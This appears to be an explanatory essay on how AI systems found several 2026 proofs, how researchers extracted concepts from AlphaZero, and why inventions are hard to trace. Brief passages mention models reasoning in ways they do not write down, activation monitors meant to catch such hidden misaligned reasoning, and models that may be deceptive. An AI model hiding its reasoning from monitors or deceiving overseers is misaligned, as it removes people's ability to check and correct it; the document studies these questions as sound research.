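Lindsey gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its focus. The team used to focus on a long-term programme to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable components. Over the past year, it has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, much as Google DeepMind's team did in 2025. It now works on detecting misaligned reasoning that models do not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside more basic research on how models reason and generalise. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to develop and test monitors that inspect activations directly, because a model's written output may reveal less and less of its reasoning.

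## What is known about how AI systems found recent proofs

Outsiders can study how an AI system found a proof only from what the people involved chose to publish. For four results from 2026, the published record ranges from a log with times to the minute to a single footnote.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. With spacing 1/5 it has 12, because points such as the one three steps across and four steps up are also one unit away (3² + 4² = 5²). Using finer grids of this kind, Erdős showed that the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above 0, the number of pairs eventually stays below n^(1+ε).

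OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arrangements of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The model's idea came from algebraic number theory, and it starts from another way of looking at Erdős's grid. Treat each grid point as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. In this system the prime 5 splits into two factors, 2 + i and 2 − i. Dividing one by the other gives a number of length exactly 1:

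(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5

This is the step "three across, four up" on the grid with spacing 1/5. Other primes that split, such as 13, give more steps of length 1. But Erdős's grids gain so little because each new prime also makes the denominator larger and the grid finer, so it takes more points to fill the same area.

The model replaced these complex numbers with larger number systems, called number fields, whose grids have many dimensions. In suitable fields, a fixed set of ordinary primes splits into more and more factors as the dimension grows. The number of steps of length 1 then grows exponentially, while the denominator stays the same. The construction cuts a bounded piece out of the grid and projects it onto the plane. Suppose that a piece of dimension f has at most Aᶠ points and at least Bᶠ pairs one unit apart, with B larger than A. Then:

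number of pairs ≥ n^(log B / log A)

With A = 100 and B = 110, the exponent is about 1.02 however large f becomes.

This works only if the grids don't become too sparse as the dimension grows. Number theorists already knew how to ensure that, using infinite towers of fields that Golod and Shafarevich first constructed. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians who examined the proof, lists earlier uses of such towers in error-correcting codes and in packing spheres. It also traces the way the proof produces steps of length 1 to earlier work on a different problem. The new ingredient they identify in the model's proof is letting the dimension of the number field grow without limit.

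Opinions differ on how original that was. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* argues that the model pioneered no new techniques, and notes that Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, had briefly considered a similar approach but dropped it because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. A column from the Mathematical Association of America mainly credits the model with supposing that Erdős was wrong and persisting. But Arul Shankar, another of the nine, thinks the paper shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". These views are compatible if combining known techniques can itself be original.

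OpenAI published the proof, the companion paper and what it calls an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the company did not release the original output, and describes the published reasoning as a "rewritten summary". According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one go, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the proof's presentation.

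The companion paper quotes a passage of the chain of thought in which the key idea seems to enter. The passage says that the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers, though perhaps of enormous degree. It then raises the possibility that the enormous degree could be a source of counterexamples, and adds, "Number fields deserve a closer look." This gives a plausible reason for turning to number fields, but it does not show what happened inside the network to produce that step, or how many other directions the full chain explored.

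The nine mathematicians also call the reason for a smaller choice "unclear". The model built its towers in steps of degree 3, although steps of degree 2 are slightly simpler to write down. They found only one line in the chain of thought that mentions "nuisances" with degree 2.

OpenAI could investigate further by running the model again and comparing successful and failed attempts, since it solved the problem about half the time with the largest token budget. Researchers could look for the sentences after which the attempts diverge, much as Bogdan and colleagues did with competition problems. Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. At least for GPT-5.5, choosing the direction may have been harder than carrying out the argument.

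### The Jacobian conjecture

In 2026 Claude found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These maps turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map takes (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes it by taking (x, y) to (x − y², y). The determinant of a map's Jacobian is the factor by which the map scales small areas or volumes, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. According to the conjecture, if this factor is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

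Anyone can check such a counterexample by computing the Jacobian determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. In a July 2026 post, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that this one is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. If so, something must have guided the search.

Tao's reconstruction can make the formula less mysterious, but Tao already had the formula when he began. More than one line of thought could lead to the same polynomials, so a reconstruction can't show which one Claude followed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a post about a different result, mentions the discovery in a footnote. The only detail given there is that the prompt included encouragement along the lines of "believe in yourself".

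### The share of zeta zeros on the critical line

That post is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros describe how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter here lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. In August 2026 an unreleased research version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

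Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. When Sumner asked again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 sub-agents, which are separate runs of Claude with their own tasks. Two of them developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to those ideas, and 30 tried to find new ones and failed. The rest checked the arguments or helped write the paper.

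Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the proof, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. A Lean version passed comparator. Anthropic published Claude's explanation of how it reached the result and detailed transcripts. One of these, Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), follows a sub-agent called E2, which took three and a half hours to find an argument that at least half of the zeros are on the line.

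E2 worked with an expression called the Weil form, which mathematicians can calculate either from the zeros or from the primes. The form is positive in some directions of a space and may be negative in others. Each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive direction. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and a pair also accounts for at most one positive direction, although it counts as two zeros. Suppose that a stretch has N zeros, all different, with L of them on the line and Q pairs off it, and that the form has P positive directions. Then:

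N = L + 2Q

P ≤ L + Q

Doubling the second line and subtracting the first gives:

L ≥ 2P − N

With 100 zeros and at least 75 positive directions, at least 50 zeros must be on the line.

The remaining task is to show that P is large without knowing where the zeros are. The form has a list of numbers called eigenvalues, one for each independent direction, and P is how many of them are positive. If their sum S₁ is positive and the sum of their squares is S₂, then:

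P ≥ S₁² / S₂

For eigenvalues of 3, 1 and 0, the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares is 16/10 = 1.6, so at least two must be positive. E2 could calculate both sums from the primes alone. In the limit, these sums imply that P is at least three quarters of N, so at least half of the zeros are on the line.

The transcript shows when the parts of this argument appeared:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
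|---|---|
| 21:29 | The coordinating Claude tells E2 to use negative directions to limit the number of zeros off the line |
| 22:18 | E2 concludes that there are no negative directions in any range it could compute |
| 22:31 | E2 writes a test script with an extra column for S₁²/S₂ |
| 23:48 | After about 37 minutes of near-silence, E2 writes out the whole argument for one half |
| 01:03 | E2 returns its result and asks for referees |

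The decisive change was to count positive directions instead of negative ones. It first appears in full at 23:48, but the extra column already contained half of it. E2 may have added that column for the new approach, or for its original task, since a large number of positive directions leaves less room for negative ones. The notes that Claude later wrote to the transcript are consistent with both explanations.

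The exported file contains none of E2's private reasoning, only the length of each pause in its output. Most of what a reader can follow is in the files and scripts E2 wrote, because it was instructed to put its reasoning there.

The transcript rules out some sources. E2 made no web searches. The files it read at the start contained no argument of this kind and did not mention Hugh Montgomery, whose 1973 work is closely related. The instructions suggested trying to prove that a positive share of the zeros is on the line, but did not suggest this method. When E2 wrote out its argument, it recognised the calculation with primes as Montgomery's, which it must have known from training. So the parts of the argument came from the literature, and E2 probably combined them in reasoning that nobody outside Anthropic can read.

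The next morning, another run replaced the inequality for P with a stronger one and reached two thirds. In *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Claude presents the result as a way to make Montgomery's argument work without assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's original post credited Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with earlier progress in this direction. Three days later, Anthropic updated the post to add that Aryan had made such progress before them, and Claude revised its paper to include more history. So even for the best-documented of the four discoveries, the first account of the work it built on was incomplete.

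Anthropic has published private reasoning from at least one other project. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes word-for-word excerpts of what Claude wrote to itself during the eleven-day run. But the excerpts are selected, and Claude was formalizing a theorem that people had already proved.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and of a generalisation of it, that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

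Many people have checked the code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compile, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independently written checker accepted them. Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran separate checks, and the Lean community confirmed that the formal statement matches the one in Lean's main library. These checks don't explain the proof or how Alpöge and Claude found it.

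Alpöge's four-page announcement is the main source on how he and Claude found their proof, and it separates his suggestions from Claude's. He writes that he suggested combining two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, then steered the work toward the similar situation in number theory. He and Claude arrived at the main construction together, with Claude supplying much of the technical work and far outpacing him near the end.

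Alpöge gives one example for other mathematicians. The proof derives from a method that Stepanov used for a version of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov found an upper limit on the number of points on a curve by building a polynomial that is zero several times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero five times over at every point, there are at most 20 points. Repeated zeros show up in a polynomial's derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it is hard to find anything similar for them.

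Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, which transfer highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each lift in a chain imitates one more repeat. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge counts this suggestion among tens of contributions from Claude that left him in awe.

The announcement is good evidence about who proposed what, because Alpöge was there and readily gives Claude credit, but it is an incomplete record of the discovery. Claude compiled the timeline, which begins on 6 October. Alpöge says that for the parts Claude knows better than he does, he is paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense. The announcement also omits the conversations, so readers cannot tell whether Claude derived its suggestion of √X, guessed it or tried other lengths first.

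Credit is also hard to divide because Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and each of Claude's suggestions followed many of Alpöge's. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between this collaboration and 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. When a model works from one prompt, any idea not in the prompt must have come from the model.

### Evidence from inside the models

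OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's posts do not mention anyone using activation-level methods, such as probes, lenses or attribution graphs, to study these discoveries. Rubinstein's list of checks on the Riemann proof covers only the Lean code. Someone may have used activation-level methods without reporting it in these sources.

For now, only the companies could try to use interpretability to check how their models reached the unit distance and zeta results, because the models are unreleased and their weights are private. Someone with the weights could recompute the activations by running the model over the text of the original session, but they would need all of that text, including the private reasoning that the published versions leave out.

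### Simplifying a proof after the fact

Mathematicians have put much more work into making AI proofs readable. Wouter van Doorn, who solves Erdős problems in his spare time, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* that he studies the model's idea until he understands it, then simplifies and generalises it. He says that most of the credit for his recent papers should go to AI, but that his final proofs are simpler and easier to read than the model's.

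The nine mathematicians did the same for the unit distance proof. The model used many primes and had to balance their number against the sparseness of the grid. After reading the proof, Sawin saw that a single prime would do, and the companion paper uses the prime 101. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. Their version fits on a few pages and guarantees an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but that is enough to disprove the conjecture. Bloom and three others also used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

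The companion paper's simplified proof explains the result better than the original, but it is a worse guide to how the model found the result. The simplified proof uses one prime and towers built in steps of degree 2, neither of which the model chose.

The Riemann proof needed far more simplification. Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. Jay (2026) reported in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the proof's files contained any comments. The final argument takes up 6.6% of the code, and the rest builds the mathematics it needs. One project automatically deleted everything the theorems did not depend on, but this removed only about 8% of the code, and the shortened version never compiled.

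Rewriting worked much better than deleting. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two new editions that they had made with Claude. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, gives exact line counts for most of the versions:

| Version | Date | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 November | 17,507,967 |
| Original after trimming by volunteers | 26 November | 13,737,791 |
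| Readable edition, with documentation | 25 November | 477,927 |
| Compact edition, code only | 25 November | about 76,000 |

Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves the same five theorems. An ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two, while the original takes 21 hours on a powerful machine.

Then progress slowed. By the morning of 27 November, contributors had merged more than 2,000 further changes into the readable edition, but it was still about 480,000 lines long. Dehaye, a mathematician who once worked on a related problem, thinks that small edits can't achieve much more and that a much shorter proof needs a bigger mathematical step.

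A shorter proof may still be hard to understand. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the Lean code, outlines the proof in three steps. The first uses number theory, including the chains of theta lifts, to put an upper bound on certain sums over primes. The second uses analysis to show that a zero to the right of the critical line would violate this bound. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros to the left. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft explanation with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces that step to thirteen hypotheses and does not fully prove any of them.

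If Rubinstein finishes rewriting the argument and every number theorist can follow it, they would know why a chain of √X lifts works, but not why Claude suggested one. Rewriting may even destroy evidence about this. Alpöge warns that he may have built strange choices into the original argument. Any such choices are traces of how he and Claude found it, and a good editor would remove them.

A detailed record of a discovery can be a poor explanation of the proof. E2's 68-page transcript records crashed scripts, a slow computer and an approach that E2 abandoned. Anthropic's mathematicians wrote a separate note for experts who wanted the argument.

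Readers also have to check that a readable text describes the proof that Lean accepted. OpenAI released a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow as both a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two did not correspond, according to Torres's summary of their paper. If the written argument is wrong and only the Lean one is sound, someone could study the written version closely and learn little about why the theorem is true.

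### Whether an unintelligible proof is enough

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof nobody can understand does not serve the purpose of mathematics. Some mathematicians agree. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that "the goal of mathematics is to understand mathematical phenomena", and that people therefore have to be involved. On this view, the Lean code makes it certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true but does not yet provide understanding, which is the main purpose of a proof.

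One reply is that a theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. Mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Those results no longer need the assumption, and their own proofs are no harder to read than before. People may also come to understand a proof that is unintelligible at first. This one shrank to less than 1% of its original length in five days, and people could start working on an explanation only because Alpöge had released the proof.

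This is a good reason to publish such proofs, but much of their value would then depend on people understanding the mathematics later, which is not guaranteed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas in the Riemann proof.

Neither side needs to know how the model found the proof. Mathematicians have never required that of one another, and human discoveries seldom leave a full record. Daniel Litt, one of the nine who examined the unit distance proof, told Castelvecchi that "we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math". But colleagues can at least ask a mathematician where an idea came from and get a first-hand answer. A model will also produce an explanation if asked, but it may be no more faithful than Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59.

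## Extracting new concepts from a chess program

Mathematicians have learned from AI-written proofs by studying the text. In chess, researchers instead searched the activations of the program AlphaZero for ideas that the best human players lack, then tested whether those players could learn them.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and reached superhuman strength. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search explores possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes to look for known human concepts in the network and found many of them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) later looked for concepts that nobody had labelled.

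Another chess network gives some reason to expect concepts that people don't have. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may hold new concepts, or familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

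### From a line of play to a concept

Schut and colleagues represented each concept as a direction in activation space. To find one, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search rated highest with one it rated lower from the same position. They ignored pairs of continuations with similar ratings, since the choice between the two could be arbitrary.

Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of the rejected one. The researchers looked for a list of numbers v that scores the preferred line higher throughout:

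v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the activations were (3, 1) and then (4, 2) on the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 5) on the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) works, because 3 is more than 1 and 4 is more than 2. The direction (0, 1) fails at both steps. When several directions work, the method favours one that uses few of the network's numbers. The researchers also added rejected lines that branched off later, which left fewer directions that worked. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

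The researchers focused on layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one such layer, the activations covered 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength chose different moves.

This layer has 16,384 numbers, so a direction that satisfies the inequalities is easy to find, but many such directions fit only a single position. The researchers therefore filtered the directions in two ways.

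The researchers first filtered the candidate concepts by testing whether another network could learn them from examples. This student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in less than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to imitate AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. They discarded 97.6% of the candidates at this stage.

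The other filter was novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each direction v from the main directions in the activations for human games, and again from those for AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this number was positive no matter how many directions they used to rebuild the concept. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates after both filters. The measure compares what people play with what AlphaZero plays, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could still count as new.

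A direction that passes both filters distinguishes the lines AlphaZero ranks higher and picks out positions that another network can learn from. AlphaZero may not use that direction to choose its moves, though, and neither filter tests this with a causal intervention.

### Four grandmasters

The researchers then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each player first solved a set of puzzles covering three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. After studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, they solved a new set of the same size for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

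| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16. Overall, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

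Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary by chance, looks too small. If the scores rose on 8 concepts, fell on 2 and increased by 11 puzzles in total, the standard error across concepts should be at least 0.3. The gain may still be real, but it is less certain than the published standard error implies. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

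The larger problem is that the study had no control group. The puzzles were split into sets at random, with only four per concept, so the second set may have been easier. The players may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but consider it less likely for players who routinely look for non-obvious ideas.

A control group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions, as some of the student networks did. Training on a concept's positions helped student networks more than training on random ones, even when the test positions had nothing to do with the concept. Some of the grandmasters' improvement may therefore have come from studying unusually instructive positions. People can also learn from an AI's games without anyone examining its activations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human Go players improved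 after AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, by breaking away from traditional strategies.

DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games, so outsiders can't repeat the study on the same program. They could try the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open program based on AlphaZero's design.

### A concept without a name

One of the concepts shows how hard it is to describe what the method found. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the position of Black's king, so White could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose, and still have the better game.

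In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed both the queen move and the sacrifice. At first, the grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles, but solved two of four after studying AlphaZero's play. The grandmaster called the idea useful but "not natural".

It isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using an opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces, but admit that this may not capture it fully. They also mapped how it relates to concepts that people had already labelled, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give a rough idea of the concept but don't define it.

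Teaching by example meant the concept did not need a name. But without a definition, it is hard to tell whether a player learned the concept AlphaZero represents or some other rule that often leads to the same moves.

### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose creating new words for such concepts. Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study. The three researchers argue that a full account of a network's calculations is too detailed to be useful, while a remark such as "AlphaZero gives up material for a better position" is too vague. A successful word falls between these extremes, so people can reuse it in many situations and still learn something from it. Mathematicians already use such words, including "group", which replaces a definition that would otherwise take a sentence or two each time.

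A new word may also reduce confirmation bias. When researchers call part of a network a "sentiment neuron", they encourage readers to assume that it responds to what people mean by sentiment. An unfamiliar label is a reminder that it may respond to something different.

One objection is that existing words can describe any concept, if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that long descriptions are hard to combine. Someone who has the word "house" can easily form "houseboat" and "courthouse". Another objection is that machines' concepts will become more like ours as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect them to become less like ours once machines outperform people, because people will lack the concepts behind abilities they don't have. The researchers also acknowledge that naming a concept is not the same as understanding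 it.

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the new word. The training examples are requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, followed by answers that have the intended property.

In an early test, the researchers had Google's Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a word on the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the word to ask for new answers, Gemma gave those requested as "extremely" the word an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". One of the "extremely not" answers was a refusal, and refusals were often among Gemma's lowest-scoring answers. The difference is small, but the word revealed something about the model's own standard.

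Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven properties, such as flattery and brevity, without giving the model any definitions. A stronger model then condensed its replies to twelve questions about each word into a description. To test a description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured:

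share of gap closed = (score − ordinary score) / (score of training examples − ordinary score)

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, for example, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. A description that brought the average down to about 22 would close half the gap. These are some of the results:

| Property | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
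|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some synonyms made little sense to people. In an informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average. The same request shortened the replies of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

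The test measures a description's effect, so a description can pass without being an accurate definition. The researchers had trained one word on intentionally incorrect answers. The model's description of it called for random words, cut-off sentences and misspellings, and it closed 127% of the gap. Such replies are wrong, but the description would give a reader a poor idea of what the word meant. People could recognise a bad definition here because they had chosen all seven properties in advance, but they would have no such check for a concept they did not already have.

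Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that models teach their concepts to people through conversation, adapting to what each person knows. They warn that this depends on a cooperative model and is less suitable when a model may be deceptive.

### Attempts on other games and in science

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) take a different approach to naming concepts. Their method, BinProp, has a language model look for properties that appear in the continuation of one move but not another, and describe them in ordinary language. They score an explanation by how well the pattern it describes generalizes to new positions. Language models did surprisingly badly when asked directly for explanations, and BinProp nearly tripled their average score. But BinProp's explanations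 come from the moves, so they may describe the game well without describing what the chess program represents.

In science, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to look for unfamiliar features. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. Earlier research had linked the disease to chemical marks on DNA but not to fragment length.

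The researchers then built a simple classifier that used only fragment lengths. On 25 people from a separate study, it had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a classifier that used chemical marks. With so few people, the plausible range for the 0.78 is 0.56 to 0.95. Goodfire also cautions that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Studying the model led people to a new use for fragment length, a familiar quantity, which is easier to explain than a new concept.

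Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, similarly extract features from medical models and interpret them as coded clinical concepts. This makes the features easier to use but expresses them in an existing vocabulary. New concepts are also difficult to evaluate because there is no answer key for them, so *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests its method by checking whether it can rediscover known ones.

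Sometimes the model has no good concept to extract. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, describe a study of models that accurately predicted the paths of planets without learning Newton's laws. They also cite evidence that scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, mainly represents which genes are active together rather than which genes control others. Even so, *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports extracting from the same model a competitive algorithm for studying how blood cells develop. Extracted knowledge can therefore be useful without correctly describing the underlying biology.

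### What mathematics offers in place of a chessboard

None of these projects extracted a new mathematical concept. Chess gave Schut and colleagues several advantages that mathematics offers only in part.

Every chess position has the same format, so researchers can easily compare activations across thousands of positions. Proofs vary in length and notation, and one idea may be spread over many pages. A formal proof in Lean is more uniform because Lean tracks what remains to be proved after each step. But models often work out an argument in ordinary language first, as Claude's sub-agent E2 did with the zeta zeros.

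AlphaZero's search also gave researchers ready-made continuations to compare, because it explored several from the same position and rated each one. A language model usually writes only one continuation. Researchers can make it write others, as Bogdan and colleagues did for competition problems, but this takes far more computation.

Proof checkers are an excellent test of finished proofs, but mathematics has no equally good way to rate a half-finished argument or judge whether an idea will be useful elsewhere. Researchers could rate a half-finished argument by the share of a model's continuations that succeed, as Subhnil and colleagues did, but this works only on problems that the model can sometimes solve.

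Examples are probably the scarcest resource for applying this method to mathematics. Each chess concept appeared in enough positions to train and test a student network and still provide puzzles for grandmasters, but a new mathematical idea may have appeared in only one proof. People can sometimes find further uses for it, as Bloom and three others did when they applied techniques related to the unit distance proof to sums and products. Until they do, there are no further examples for testing whether a student network has learned the idea.

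The novelty filter would also be hard to transfer to language models. AlphaZero was trained without human games, whereas language models learn mathematics largely from human writing. The unit distance proof combined tools that number theorists already had, so a filter for directions missing from human mathematics might have discarded the proof's main idea.

A version of the grandmaster test would be easier to arrange. Researchers could give mathematicians a set of problems, let them study a model's solutions, and then test them on new problems. A control group would study ordinary solutions instead. Competition problems would be practical because they are plentiful and take hours at most, but their solutions mostly use ideas that mathematicians already know. Research problems are more likely to require new ideas, but few mathematicians could solve a dozen of them for an experiment.

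## Why the invention of a concept is harder to trace than a calculation

When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, researchers knew beforehand that 21 should appear among its activations. Nobody studying a model working on the unit distance conjecture would have known to look for number fields of ever-growing degree. Five arguments suggest that this difference makes an invention much harder to trace than a calculation, although some are weaker than they first appear, and their strength depends on the kind of invention.

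### Combining, exploring and transforming

The philosopher Margaret Boden divides new ideas into three kinds. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, describes them in general terms, but each has examples in mathematics:

- Combining links familiar ideas that nobody had linked before. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture applied towers of number fields, which number theorists already knew, to a question about points in the plane.
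- Exploring means searching a space whose rules stay the same. Mathematicians had long known what a polynomial map was, and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is one that nobody had found.
- Transforming changes a rule, which makes new ideas possible. Mathematicians used to take it for granted that multiplying two numbers in either order gives the same product. In 1843 William Rowan Hamilton dropped this rule and obtained the quaternions, in which i × j = k but j × i = −k.

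Boden sees no sharp line between exploring and transforming, because even a trivial change of rule allows something new. Bessis (2026) gives an example in *The fall of the theorem economy*. While doing research in algebra, Bessis replaced the axioms of Garside theory, a specialised subject, with slightly more general ones, which made a new theorem easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the right definitions. An important invention may therefore leave only a small trace in the text, such as an altered definition followed by pages of routine work.

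In 2009 Boden thought combining ideas would be the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for computers, because telling which combinations are worth having takes a rich store of knowledge. Language models now have such a store, and the unit distance proof is a good example of what they can do with it.

### Ideas without names

Any method that turns activations into words has to use existing words, but an idea the model has just formed has no word yet. A readout may therefore show only related ideas, leaving the reader to guess the rest.

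The Jacobian lens has this problem even with established names longer than one token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports some readings that the researchers could not interpret. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or meaningful content they fail to recognise. Researchers could easily mistake a new mathematical idea for noise.

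The best reply is that a phrase can describe a concept that no single word names. Mathematicians define every new concept in terms their readers already know, and "number fields whose degree grows without limit" describes the key idea of the unit distance proof quite well. Natural language autoencoders can write phrases like this, and in one test they described something that their training text never mentioned.

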